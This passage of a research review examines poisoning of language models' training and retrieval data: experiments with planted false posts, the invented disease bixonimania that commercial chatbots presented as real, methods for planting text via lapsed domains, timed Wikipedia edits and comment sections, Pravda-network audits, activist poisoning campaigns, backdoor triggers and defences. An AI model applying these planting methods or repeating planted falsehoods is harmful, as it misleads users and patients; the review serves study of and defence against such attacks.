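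The false posts caused only part of this, because such a small model is already unreliable on the question. Models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions out of 96, often because they also answered 133, and models trained on corrected posts made 48. No model in any condition reported 24 at the end.

Giving the models the right information in the prompt was much more effective. When the prompt explained the difference between charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests, though three still gave the wrong number of people charged. In the New York University study, adding a reliable abstract to the prompt had not significantly reduced harmful text. The results may differ because the bushfire prompts addressed the exact error, while a search for the closest abstract may return one that is only loosely related. The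 correct prompt did not change the models' weights, so the false story could return when someone asked without it.

### High doses, small models and few runs

The doses in the capital game were far higher than is plausible on the web. For the two smallest models, the 1,000 false statements per country made up about 35 per cent of the training tokens, compared with 0.1 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. When Tian and Rizoiu spread a total of 999 false statements over all the target countries, neither model wrote a false capital in reply to any of 55 prompts. The probability of the false answer's first token still rose from less than 1 per cent to about 13 per cent.

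The bushfire dose was lower, but it was part of a short final round of training on a small model, with no later clean text to weaken it. One run with 25 false passages, or 0.44 per cent of the tokens, produced the arrest claim in 6 of 12 answers, about as often as the matching run with 100. A single run is too little evidence to tell how the effect depends on the dose.

The largest model tested in the game has 48 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them at a time, and the others have at most 9 billion. Larger models were not consistently less affected, since Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was affected far more than Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. Nobody has run the game on a leading commercial model.

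Chance differences between runs were also large. With the false bushfire posts, the three runs produced 5, 2 and 8 arrest claims out of 12. On the general exam, one control trained on true capitals scored 61.1 per cent and another scored 73.3. The first control's low score made its poisoned partner look 10.4 points better than a clean model. Tian and Rizoiu state that their main table averages five runs per model, but the figures for the two smallest models match those from a set of three runs, so those averages may come from fewer than five.

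The models trained on the real bushfire posts were research copies. Tian and Rizoiu do not suggest that any chatbot in public use was trained on the posts or repeated the arson story because of them.

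## The invented disease that chatbots repeated

A case from Sweden, unlike the bushfire experiment, involved chatbots that the public was already using. In March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a doctoral researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team began publishing material online about bixonimania, an eyelid condition they had made up. Within weeks, chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were presenting it as real, and in November a medical journal did too.

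In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström tells Scientific American that the idea came from her lectures to medical and psychology students, few of whom knew how developers build language models. She wanted an example they could follow from its first mention on the web to a chatbot's answer. The experiment used no trigger phrase, so anyone who asked about the condition or described matching symptoms might get the false answer.

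### Two blog posts and two preprints

The team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers share studies before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes bixonimania as real |
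| 26 April 2024 | First preprint goes online (submitted on 15 April) |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server marks the second preprint as withdrawn |

The April preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink and affects about 1 in 90,000 people. Its four invented authors claim that their program recognises the disorder in photographs with 92 per cent accuracy. The May preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), claims to be a randomised controlled trial "with an r-BS design".

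The team filled the papers with warning signs. "Mania" is a psychiatric term that no eye specialist would use for an eyelid condition. The lead author is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that Google Translate renders as "the Lying Loser", according to Osmanovic Thunström. His university and its city do not exist. The April preprint thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise, and names the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder. One entry in its reference list is labelled "Fictional Reference". The preprint's results section includes the statement that "this entire paper is made up".

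The abstract of the April preprint contains no such admission. It looks ordinary unless the reader knows that light of 500 to 700 nanometres, which the paper calls blue, is mostly green, yellow and red. Someone who read only the abstract would therefore miss the clearest warnings, and a language model would not receive them if its search tool supplied only the opening of the page.

### What the chatbots answered

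Chris Stokel-Walker made the experiment widely known in *Nature* in April 2026. He reported answers that chatbots had given in April 2024, which *Smithsonian* magazine repeats. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. The chatbots gave some of these answers to questions that named the condition and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

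Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking* adds that Gemini advised users to see an eye doctor and that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave the invented figure of 1 in 90,000.

In Osmanovic Thunström's own account, the chatbot made the error less readily than some press coverage suggests. When she described red or pink eyelids, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out, it moved on to screens and blue light, then to other pigment disorders, and only then to bixonimania.

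The published answers are selected examples. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine reports how often the team put each question to each chatbot or how many answers were correct, so there is no way to calculate a success rate like those in the laboratory studies. The examples show that several commercial chatbots could repeat the falsehood, but not how often an ordinary user would have seen it.

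### Whether the chatbots learned the claim or looked it up

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training data. She told Scientific American that commercial models are trained largely on the web archive Common Crawl, so anything it collects may reappear in their answers. She also mentioned that chatbots now take in live information from the internet.

The dates suggest that the earliest answer came from web search rather than training. The Greek newspaper article *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (To Vima, 2026) dates Copilot's reply to 13 April 2024, two days before the team submitted the first preprint. Only the blog posts could have been online then, and the older one had appeared just four weeks earlier. Microsoft would have had to collect the post, train a model on it, then test and release the model in those four weeks, a process that normally takes many months. Copilot could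 also search the web through Bing, which might list a new page within days. This argument relies on a date from one newspaper, but the other answers from that April also appeared very early to have come from training.

The small amount of text also makes training an unlikely explanation. The team had published four documents by May 2024, whereas the smallest successful pretraining attack described earlier used 250. However, bixonimania had an advantage over most planted falsehoods because there were no true statements about it to compete with the false ones, and the earlier experiments did not test an invented subject on such a small scale. Osmanovic Thunström had expected the word to have too few mentions to show up.

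A third possibility is that the chatbots guessed. A language model asked about an unfamiliar medical word may produce a plausible description, and Copilot's "intriguing and relatively rare condition" would fit almost any unknown disease. Gemini's mention of blue light is more specific, but some of the questions had already mentioned it. Perplexity's figure of 1 in 90,000 is much harder to guess. When ChatGPT named the disease after being given only symptoms, the name must have come from the planted text, from someone else's copy of it or from earlier in the conversation.

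To distinguish guesswork from copying, the team could have invented a second disease as a control, published nothing about it and asked the chatbots the same questions. If the chatbots had described that disease just as confidently, the blog posts and preprints would have had little influence on some of the answers about the first.

A record of the pages that a chatbot fetched would show directly whether an answer came from search. Open models would allow a further test, because anyone can run them without a search tool and measure the probability of each possible answer. For each model, an investigator could calculate

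trace of training = log P("90,000" | question about bixonimania) − log P("90,000" | same question about an unpublished invented disease)

If models had learned the planted text during training, this number should be near zero in models whose training data ends before March 2024 and clearly positive in some with later data. Where the training data is public, as with Olmo, the investigator could also search it for the word.

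In 2026, about a month after *Nature*'s report, a columnist for Hindustan Times asked ChatGPT about bixonimania. It did not recognise the word and suggested a typing error, slang or a joke. The columnist took this as a sign that ChatGPT had improved. A web search should have found news coverage of the hoax by then, so the answer probably came from the model's weights alone. If so, the weights held little or nothing about bixonimania two years after the preprints appeared. This is only one answer from an unnamed version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI may have changed something in the meantime.

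Hindustan Times also cites a book by the physician Robert Wachter, in which the investor Bob Kocher calls this kind of contamination "data poisoning". The evidence from 2024 fits corrupted retrieval better than poisoned training data. The planted pages could have entered a training set, but nobody has shown that a model learned the disease in training.

### The journal article that cited the hoax

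In November 2024 the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 people with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. The researchers found that patients with the severe form spent an average of 6.6 hours a day in front of screens, compared with 3.1 hours for those with the mild form. In discussing this result, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They cited the May preprint for this, and their reference list gives its full title, including the "r-BS design".

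The invented disease suited their argument because it seemed to confirm a link between screens and dark eyelids, but it did not affect their measurements. They had finished seeing patients in July 2024 and did not diagnose anyone with bixonimania.

Some press accounts refer to several papers that cited the hoax, but they identify only this article. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that other authors cited her preprints and that reviewers caught the citations before publication, though she says she cannot know.

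*Cureus* retracted the article 16 months after publishing it, and only after *Nature* contacted the journal, according to Hindustan Times. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), explains that the journal's staff lost confidence in the work's accuracy and origin because it contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The three researchers disagreed with the decision.

### Corrections by the preprint server and the companies

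The May preprint stayed online for 23 months. The server's withdrawal statement, dated three days after *Nature*'s report, describes the content as fabricated. Smithsonian magazine reports that the server took down both preprints. According to QOSHE's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease* (2026), a repost of an Upworthy article, however, Osmanovic Thunström decided to retract them herself and planned to keep them somewhere private, where curious people could still read them but web crawlers could not.

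The text of both preprints may remain on other sites after the originals are removed, because the team published them under a licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute them with credit.

The chatbots' answers also changed. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* cites *Nature* as reporting that in April 2026, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or fringe. When Straight Arrow News later asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude about dark circles or sore, itchy eyes, none of them mentioned bixonimania. Asked whether the symptoms could be bixonimania, all three answered that it was not a real disease.

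Neither Straight Arrow News nor Smithsonian magazine reports an explanation from the companies. The companies may have corrected the answers deliberately, or their newer models may be better at rejecting dubious claims. A simpler explanation is that any search for the word now returns articles about the hoax. In that case, the chatbots could still repeat another invented disease that no journalist has exposed.

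### How the form of a falsehood affects the answer

Osmanovic Thunström presented her invented disease as academic research because she thought chatbots would treat a university and a named researcher as credible. According to To Vima, Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School thinks language models are more likely to produce false information when it looks like a medical study than when it looks like a social media post.

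A study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2026 measured a similar difference. The researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts and counted how often the models accepted a medical falsehood. The failure rate was 9 per cent when the falsehood was in a casual post and 46 per cent when it was in a clinical note. (This appears to be the research that Mount Sinai announced with lower totals of nine models and more than a million prompts.)

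The researchers put the falsehoods into the prompts, which is also where the text of a fetched web page goes, so the study is more relevant to retrieval than to training. However, its results for clinical notes may not apply to preprints. The gap between 9 and 46 per cent may partly reflect the choice of claims, because a subtle error in a hospital note can be harder to recognise than a familiar myth in a post. To isolate the effect of form, the same claim would have to appear in both a note and a post.

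The bixonimania case suggests that planted misinformation does not need an academic format for chatbots to repeat it, though that format may help. If To Vima's date is right, Copilot described the disease as real before either preprint was online, when the blog posts were the only planted sources.

### From the chatbot to the patient

A false answer can harm a patient only if the patient receives it, believes it and acts on it. Many people could receive such answers. Straight Arrow News cites recent surveys in which about one in six adults, and one in four of those under 30, used AI tools for medical advice at least once a month. The surveys do not measure how many people get a false answer or trust it.

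The press accounts don't identify any patient who was harmed, or anyone outside the research team who received the diagnosis, although Upworthy ran a headline claiming that people "started getting diagnosed". The only conversation the accounts describe step by step is Osmanovic Thunström's own. Harm could have gone unnoticed, since a person with sore eyes who followed bad advice would have had no reason to connect it with a hoax.

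The team tried to keep the risk low. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that they had consulted physicians and patients, and the Upworthy article mentions an ethics consultant. They chose a mild condition. Gemini's advice to see an eye doctor would have done little harm. But the April preprint claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. Someone with an eye infection who believed this might have bought the glasses and waited. A false claim about a serious disease would carry a much greater risk.

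### From the chatbot to the literature

Osmanovic Thunström sees the *Cureus* article as a warning to researchers who cite references from an AI tool without reading them. That may be how the preprint came to be cited in the article, but the retraction notice does not mention AI. Upworthy reports that the hoax also appeared on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, so the researchers could have found it there and cited it after reading only the title. The case proves that the hoax spread from a preprint to a journal, but not that a chatbot passed it on.

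A wider set of papers also provides evidence that chatbots affect the literature. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. In an earlier audit, the same researchers searched the freely available articles in PubMed Central, a US government archive of full papers, and flagged thousands of references as probably invented. These included 18 of the 30 references in one article on urinary surgery.

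Neither finding shows how often a false medical claim moves from a chatbot into a paper. A paper can show signs of AI-assisted writing even if its author used a chatbot only to correct grammar. The researchers point out that an audit of published papers cannot show which model invented a reference, which is partly why they then tested 26 models directly.

The invented references in the audit describe papers that do not exist, so an editor can catch them by looking them up. The bixonimania citation was harder to catch because the preprint did exist, and until April 2026 its link in the *Cureus* reference list led to a real page on the preprint server. A program that checks only whether a source exists would have approved it, so somebody had to open the paper and read it to find the error.

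### From the literature back into training data

A false answer can enter a paper, the paper can enter a training set, and later models can then repeat the claim. This could happen with the *Cureus* article because it is in PubMed Central, one of the sources in The Pile. The New York University team rated PubMed Central as "stable", but the article's sentence about bixonimania passed peer review and remained uncorrected for 16 months.

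It is unknown whether any model has learned the disease from the article. Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made chatbots treat the condition as more credible because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible for a search tool that ranks journals above blogs, but the published accounts don't compare answers from before and after November 2024. Perplexity's later description of an "emerging" disease matches the article's wording, so it may have found the article or a page that quoted it. But that would be retrieval rather than training, and a single sentence is a very small amount of training data.

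Retraction may also do less to correct a future model than to warn a human reader. The notice is a separate document from the article, so a training set can contain either one without the other. The notice also calls bixonimania only "a fictitious disease", so a model trained on both documents would have to work out which disease that was. The server's withdrawal statement is more useful here because it appears directly below a title that names the disease.

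Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page, and newspapers and magazines in several countries have described it as a hoax. Training data drawn from recent web text should therefore contain far more pages that expose the disease as invented than pages that present it as real.

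## Campaigns to plant false text on the web

Chatbots probably found the bixonimania documents with a search tool. An outsider's text can change a model's weights only if it enters a training set. Most laboratory experiments skipped that step, but two research teams have studied how outsiders could achieve it. Pro-Russian websites and online activists have published false text that seems at least partly aimed at chatbots.

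### Pages that change and edits that last just long enough

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two ways to place data in a training set without guessing which pages a developer will collect. They did not carry out either one on real data.

One way to plant false data works on datasets that are only lists of web addresses, as many large image collections are. The maintainer visits each page once and records the address and a caption. Everyone who uses the list then downloads the images again, perhaps years later. By then, some sites' registrations have lapsed and a stranger may have bought them, in which case the download contains whatever the new owner put there.

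At July 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01 per cent, or at least 40,000, of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. In a simulation on their own computers, Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 images in LAION-400M, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. They also bought some lapsed domains and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, though their own server returned only an error message.

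These prices are now mainly of historical interest, because the maintainers of six datasets have since published a cryptographic hash for each image, and the most popular download program can reject any image that doesn't match. When the team checked a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing, but a strict check would discard them all. Three collections released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

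The other way to plant false text matters more for language models, because their developers often train on stored copies of websites. Wikipedia publishes a copy of all its articles on a regular schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy. From 18 months of editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got a false edit into the copied versions of 6.5 per cent of English articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent.

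Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans would prevent anyone from reaching those percentages. But an attacker who wants to plant one false medical claim needs only one article. The team suggested holding each copy for a day and applying the volunteers' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that a day's delay would catch 90 per cent of the edits that volunteers eventually undo, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute delay. They reported the weakness to Wikipedia's parent organisation, whose researchers acknowledged it.

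### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and ordinary web pages make up nearly all the rest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines whether strangers could reach those pages through public comment sections. Its method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

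P(planted text is included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives conversion to plain text) × P(page passes the filters)

The researchers estimated the first from 181,857 pages that Common Crawl collected in late 2025. For the other two, they replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, then ran the copies through the public tools that prepare Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites.

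| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The researchers note that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's entire share. But an attacker would reach that figure only by commenting on every page that has comments. At the same rate, a small attack that gets 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would require trying about 190,000 pages chosen at random. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting, but concede that they may have overestimated the number of open pages, since a site that displays comments may still block bots.

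The number 250 comes from the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, and it does not transfer well to comments. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about a thirtieth of the text that Souly and colleagues used. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the paper's tests, rewriting preserved about two thirds of the planted claims but removed the planted text in gibberish attacks, the type known to work with few documents.

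The evidence that planted claims affect finished models is weak. The researchers trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a dose of 0.001 per cent, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, the difference fell to 2.3 points. When the planted text looked most like an ordinary comment, with no labels marking question and answer, even a dose of 0.1 per cent had no effect on the tuned model (−0.3 points). Each result is based on 20 test items for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

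Online advertisements proved ineffective for attackers. A browser loads them after the page itself, so a crawler like Common Crawl's saves the page with an empty space where the advertisement would be.

### The Pravda network and NewsGuard's audit

The Pravda ("truth") network is a large group of websites that publish pro-Russian articles in dozens of languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network launched in April 2022, covered 49 countries by early 2025, and had spread at least 207 provably false claims. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an analysis of the German edition by a journalist at the broadcaster NDR. The edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, and 80 per cent of its sources were Telegram channels. The journalist concluded that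 the articles were meant mainly for chatbots, not people.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, brought the network to wide attention in March 2025. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, NewsGuard researchers Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that the chatbots correctly identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2 per cent of answers, while 18.2 per cent were inconclusive. Seven of the ten chatbots cited the network's articles as sources, according to Daily Declaration (2025).

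Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, as evidence of intent. He told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows the ambition, but it does not establish that the Pravda network achieved it.

### The re-test that disputed the audit

Seven weeks later, four researchers in Manchester, Bern and London ran their own test, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times each in Britain and four times each in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim, 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

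Whether a chatbot cited the network depended heavily on the question. The number of answers in each row below is calculated from the test's design.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| Well-known claims that the press had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

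Alyukov and colleagues explain this with "data voids", topics that few reliable pages cover. Someone who asks about an obscure laboratory in Armenia may get a Pravda article because no newspaper has written about the subject. The researchers blame these gaps more than manipulation, arguing that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, Pravda citations would have appeared for all types of question.

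The argument is stronger for search than for training, because counting citations cannot detect a falsehood in a model's weights. Peng and colleagues found that poisoned training data also works best on obscure topics, so errors that cluster there are consistent with both explanations.

The choice of questions explains part of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. NewsGuard asked about claims that the network was spreading, whereas Alyukov and colleagues also asked about famous ones that any chatbot could check. But five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and even if all 21 false answers had been replies to those five, the rate of false answers to them would have been 13 per cent, less than half of NewsGuard's.

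Other differences must explain the rest. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots instead of four, and the companies had several weeks to react to its report. Its testers also write in character, for example as a voter or a worried parent, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither all its questions nor its rules for classifying answers, and that it designed some questions to get past safety filters. They also accuse it of counting claims that the chatbots had flagged as false, but The Decoder's breakdown lists correctly identified falsehoods separately.

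In the re-test, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but rarely or never cited Pravda sites. Nearly all of those citations were in Copilot's answers. Gemini may have used pages it did not list, learned the claims in training, or agreed with the wording of the question. A lack of reliable search results does not obviously explain its errors.

### Audits in 2026

Several organisations ran new tests in 2026. In January, NewsGuard retested five of the network's claims, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*. That month it also put ten false claims from the general news to 11 chatbots for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian group under EU sanctions. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, summarises it in *AI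 Manipulation*. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and published the results in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Pravda network's claims | 33% |
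| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Narrow and well-known Russian claims | 5% |
| NewsGuard's re-test in Pplware, January 2026 | Five Pravda claims | about 50% |
| NewsGuard's monitor, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | more than 28% |
| Demos study in Miller, 2026 | Stories from one sanctioned group | 16.6% |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

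The rates do not show a trend over time. For instance, the rate rose from 33 to 50 per cent between NewsGuard's two Pravda tests, but the five claims in the second test could have been harder to check.

GDI's rates are high partly because it counted any answer that repeated a claim, even with a warning. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20 per cent. Counting only answers that presented the claim as true lowers the rates to about 20 per cent of all answers for Claude and 34 per cent for Mistral. GDI also chose topics that it knew lacked reliable coverage, so its figures are close to a worst case.

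In the Demos study, another 31 per cent of answers used the group's stories without mentioning where they came from, and 52 per cent rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that the researchers asked leading questions about made-up stories and did not prove that Russia had rigged websites to mislead AI models. The first objection limits how far the 16.6 per cent figure applies to ordinary users. The second concerns motive, but a chatbot that repeats the story misleads its user whatever the motive was.

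Some results were more reassuring. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about recent falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The NDR journalists found the Pravda network among the sources for only 2 of 30 questions.

In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders tested whether chatbots get around EU sanctions on RT, Sputnik and other outlets. It asked six chatbots for news from these outlets, and three supplied full summaries with links, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The test did not measure how often chatbots repeat RT's claims to people who never asked for RT.

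Whether a chatbot repeats a false story can also depend on the language of the question. Pplware describes a test by France 24 in which journalists asked Copilot whether an attack on a Ukrainian flying school had killed a Dane. Copilot correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian, so an audit in English alone would have missed the error. The result fits the data-void explanation, since fewer fact-checks exist in smaller languages, but a model may also be less accurate in languages with less training text.

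### Search results or training data?

Most of the evidence about the Pravda network suggests that chatbots pick up its articles through web search rather than training. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network had infiltrated the "retrieved data" of chatbots, although press reports soon described it as an attack on training. According to NewsGuard's *Reports*, when NewsGuard later questioned Claude as a typical user would, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15 per cent of the time, each time citing Russian state-affiliated media.

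The dates also make training an unlikely cause. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a false claim that Russian state media published on 19 July 2026. Mistral answered that it had, "as of August 2026". As with Copilot's first answer about bixonimania, the delay was probably too short for the claim to have come from training. Mistral also changed its answer each of the eight times GDI asked. Some answers stated the capture as fact, and others said there was no evidence for it. Different search results, or a different reading of the same results, could produce that variation.

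If search is the cause, blocking the sites should help. GDI tested this with Claude by blocking 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for 1 with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Other websites may have carried the same claims, though the sample is too small to prove that blocking fails.

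Pravda articles could also reach models through training. If the average article has 500 tokens, the 3.6 million from 2024 come to 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.03 per cent of the pretraining text for Olmo 3. That share is 30 times the smallest one tested in the New York University study. But the articles cover many different claims in dozens of languages, and filters would remove much of the text, especially duplicates.

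*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains from its training data. This filter cannot catch the network's claims when they appear on other sites. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the disinformation research group DFRLab, documents that Wikipedia contributors regularly used Pravda sites as sources. Wikipedia is standard training material, so DFRLab raises this as a concern, but it does not claim that a model learned anything that way.

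Press accounts often treat it as proven that false text planted on the web influences models through their training data. Centrum.cz cites the 250-document experiment as evidence that this many documents can get information into any model, but the experiment planted no factual claims. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* discusses a fake American think tank, funded by Israel, whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. The column warns that whatever a chatbot ingests becomes part of its training data, where the source disappears, but it reports no test of whether any model absorbed the site's text.

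Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots, which are connected to search engines, so their results cannot show whether a false answer came from the training data or from a search. To find out, an auditor would need to repeat the questions with the search tool switched off.

### The activists who want to poison AI

According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the people behind this 2026 movement hope that future models will learn from so much corrupted material that people stop trusting them. They are not trying to make chatbots favour any country or product, and many see their actions as a form of protest.

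One meeting place for these campaigns is r/poisonAI, a Reddit forum that opened in January 2026. It had 46,000 followers by August, including people who only read, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members agree on an absurd story and post many versions of it, often written as personal experience. Developers value Reddit because it contains so much informal human writing, and the group exploits this.

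Its best-known success was a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after his vice president bit him. For a time, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed an AI-written summary with this date and cause of death to people who asked whether the president was dead. By 19 August the summary seemed to be correct again. A second account, *When the Internet Lies to AI*, also dates the false answer to June and describes the stunt as an experiment to test whether AI systems would pick up the story.

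DuckDuckGo's false answer far more likely came from search than from training. It appeared within weeks of the invented death and later disappeared without any report of a new model. AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" the information, which suggests training. There was also a data void, because news organisations write about what a living president does but seldom publish articles saying that he is alive. A search for his death may therefore return mainly hoaxes, whereas in training the same story would be mixed with an enormous amount of other text about him.

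Nobody knows whether the group has damaged any model's training. Zhang and colleagues noted that Reddit posts can end up in training sets, but nobody has published how many of the group's posts did. Because the group operates openly, developers can exclude its whole forum, though this would not exclude copies that members or amused readers post elsewhere. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that developers accept some poisoned text from Reddit because the site is also useful for learning vocabulary and jargon.

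Reddit has taken no action against the forum because it considers the content clearly satirical. A program that searches for statements about the president's health may miss the satire that a human reader would recognise, much as chatbots overlooked the references to Star Trek in the bixonimania papers. Ford also compares the group's methods with those of companies that write web pages to get their brands into chatbots' answers. The companies have more money and the same access to the web, and their claims are much less obviously false.

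### Trigger phrases in deployed models

The published accounts of these campaigns describe no trigger phrases. The rabies story and the Pravda network's claims appeared in answers to ordinary questions, so these cases are not evidence that outsiders have planted a backdoor.

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They also checked two image collections for a possible sign of one: domains that had changed hands and now supplied different pictures. They found one such domain in the collection from 2018. Its new owner was a domain speculator whose server returned an advertisement in place of every image. They found none in LAION-400M. The check covered only one method of attack on image data and did not include any language models.

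No evidence from the campaigns or from Carlini and colleagues' check confirms that an outsider has used web text to plant a trigger phrase in a deployed language model. The Gaperon models contain a trigger phrase from pretraining, but their own makers planted it. An outsider's trigger could have gone unnoticed, because the audits asked ordinary questions, which would not set off a rare trigger. The activists publicised their success with DuckDuckGo, but someone who had planted a working backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret.

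## Finding and removing poisoned data and hidden triggers

Developers can look for signs of poisoning in the training data, the finished model or the model's answers. No single check catches every kind, because a tool that finds gibberish or trigger phrases may miss a fluent falsehood that appears whenever someone raises the subject.

### Records and hashes

A provenance record lists where each piece of training text came from, when the developer collected it and what anyone changed afterwards. It is most useful once someone has discovered a problem. A developer who learns that a website publishes hoaxes can find and remove that site's pages and work out which models trained on them. However, a record identifies only the immediate source. If a Wikipedia contributor repeats a claim from a Pravda site, the record for that text will list Wikipedia as the source.

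Cryptographic hashes show whether a file has changed since the developer collected it, so they block the attack through lapsed web domains that Carlini and colleagues described. They do not detect text that was false from the start. The bixonimania preprints would have passed every hash check because nobody tampered with them after publication.

### Why fluent false prose passes the filters

Developers also filter web text by language and quality before training on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes deleting near-duplicates as the usual last step.

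Deleting duplicates limits attacks that rely on repetition, as the larger doses in the New York University study did. It does little against articles that differ from one another, which a language model can write cheaply.

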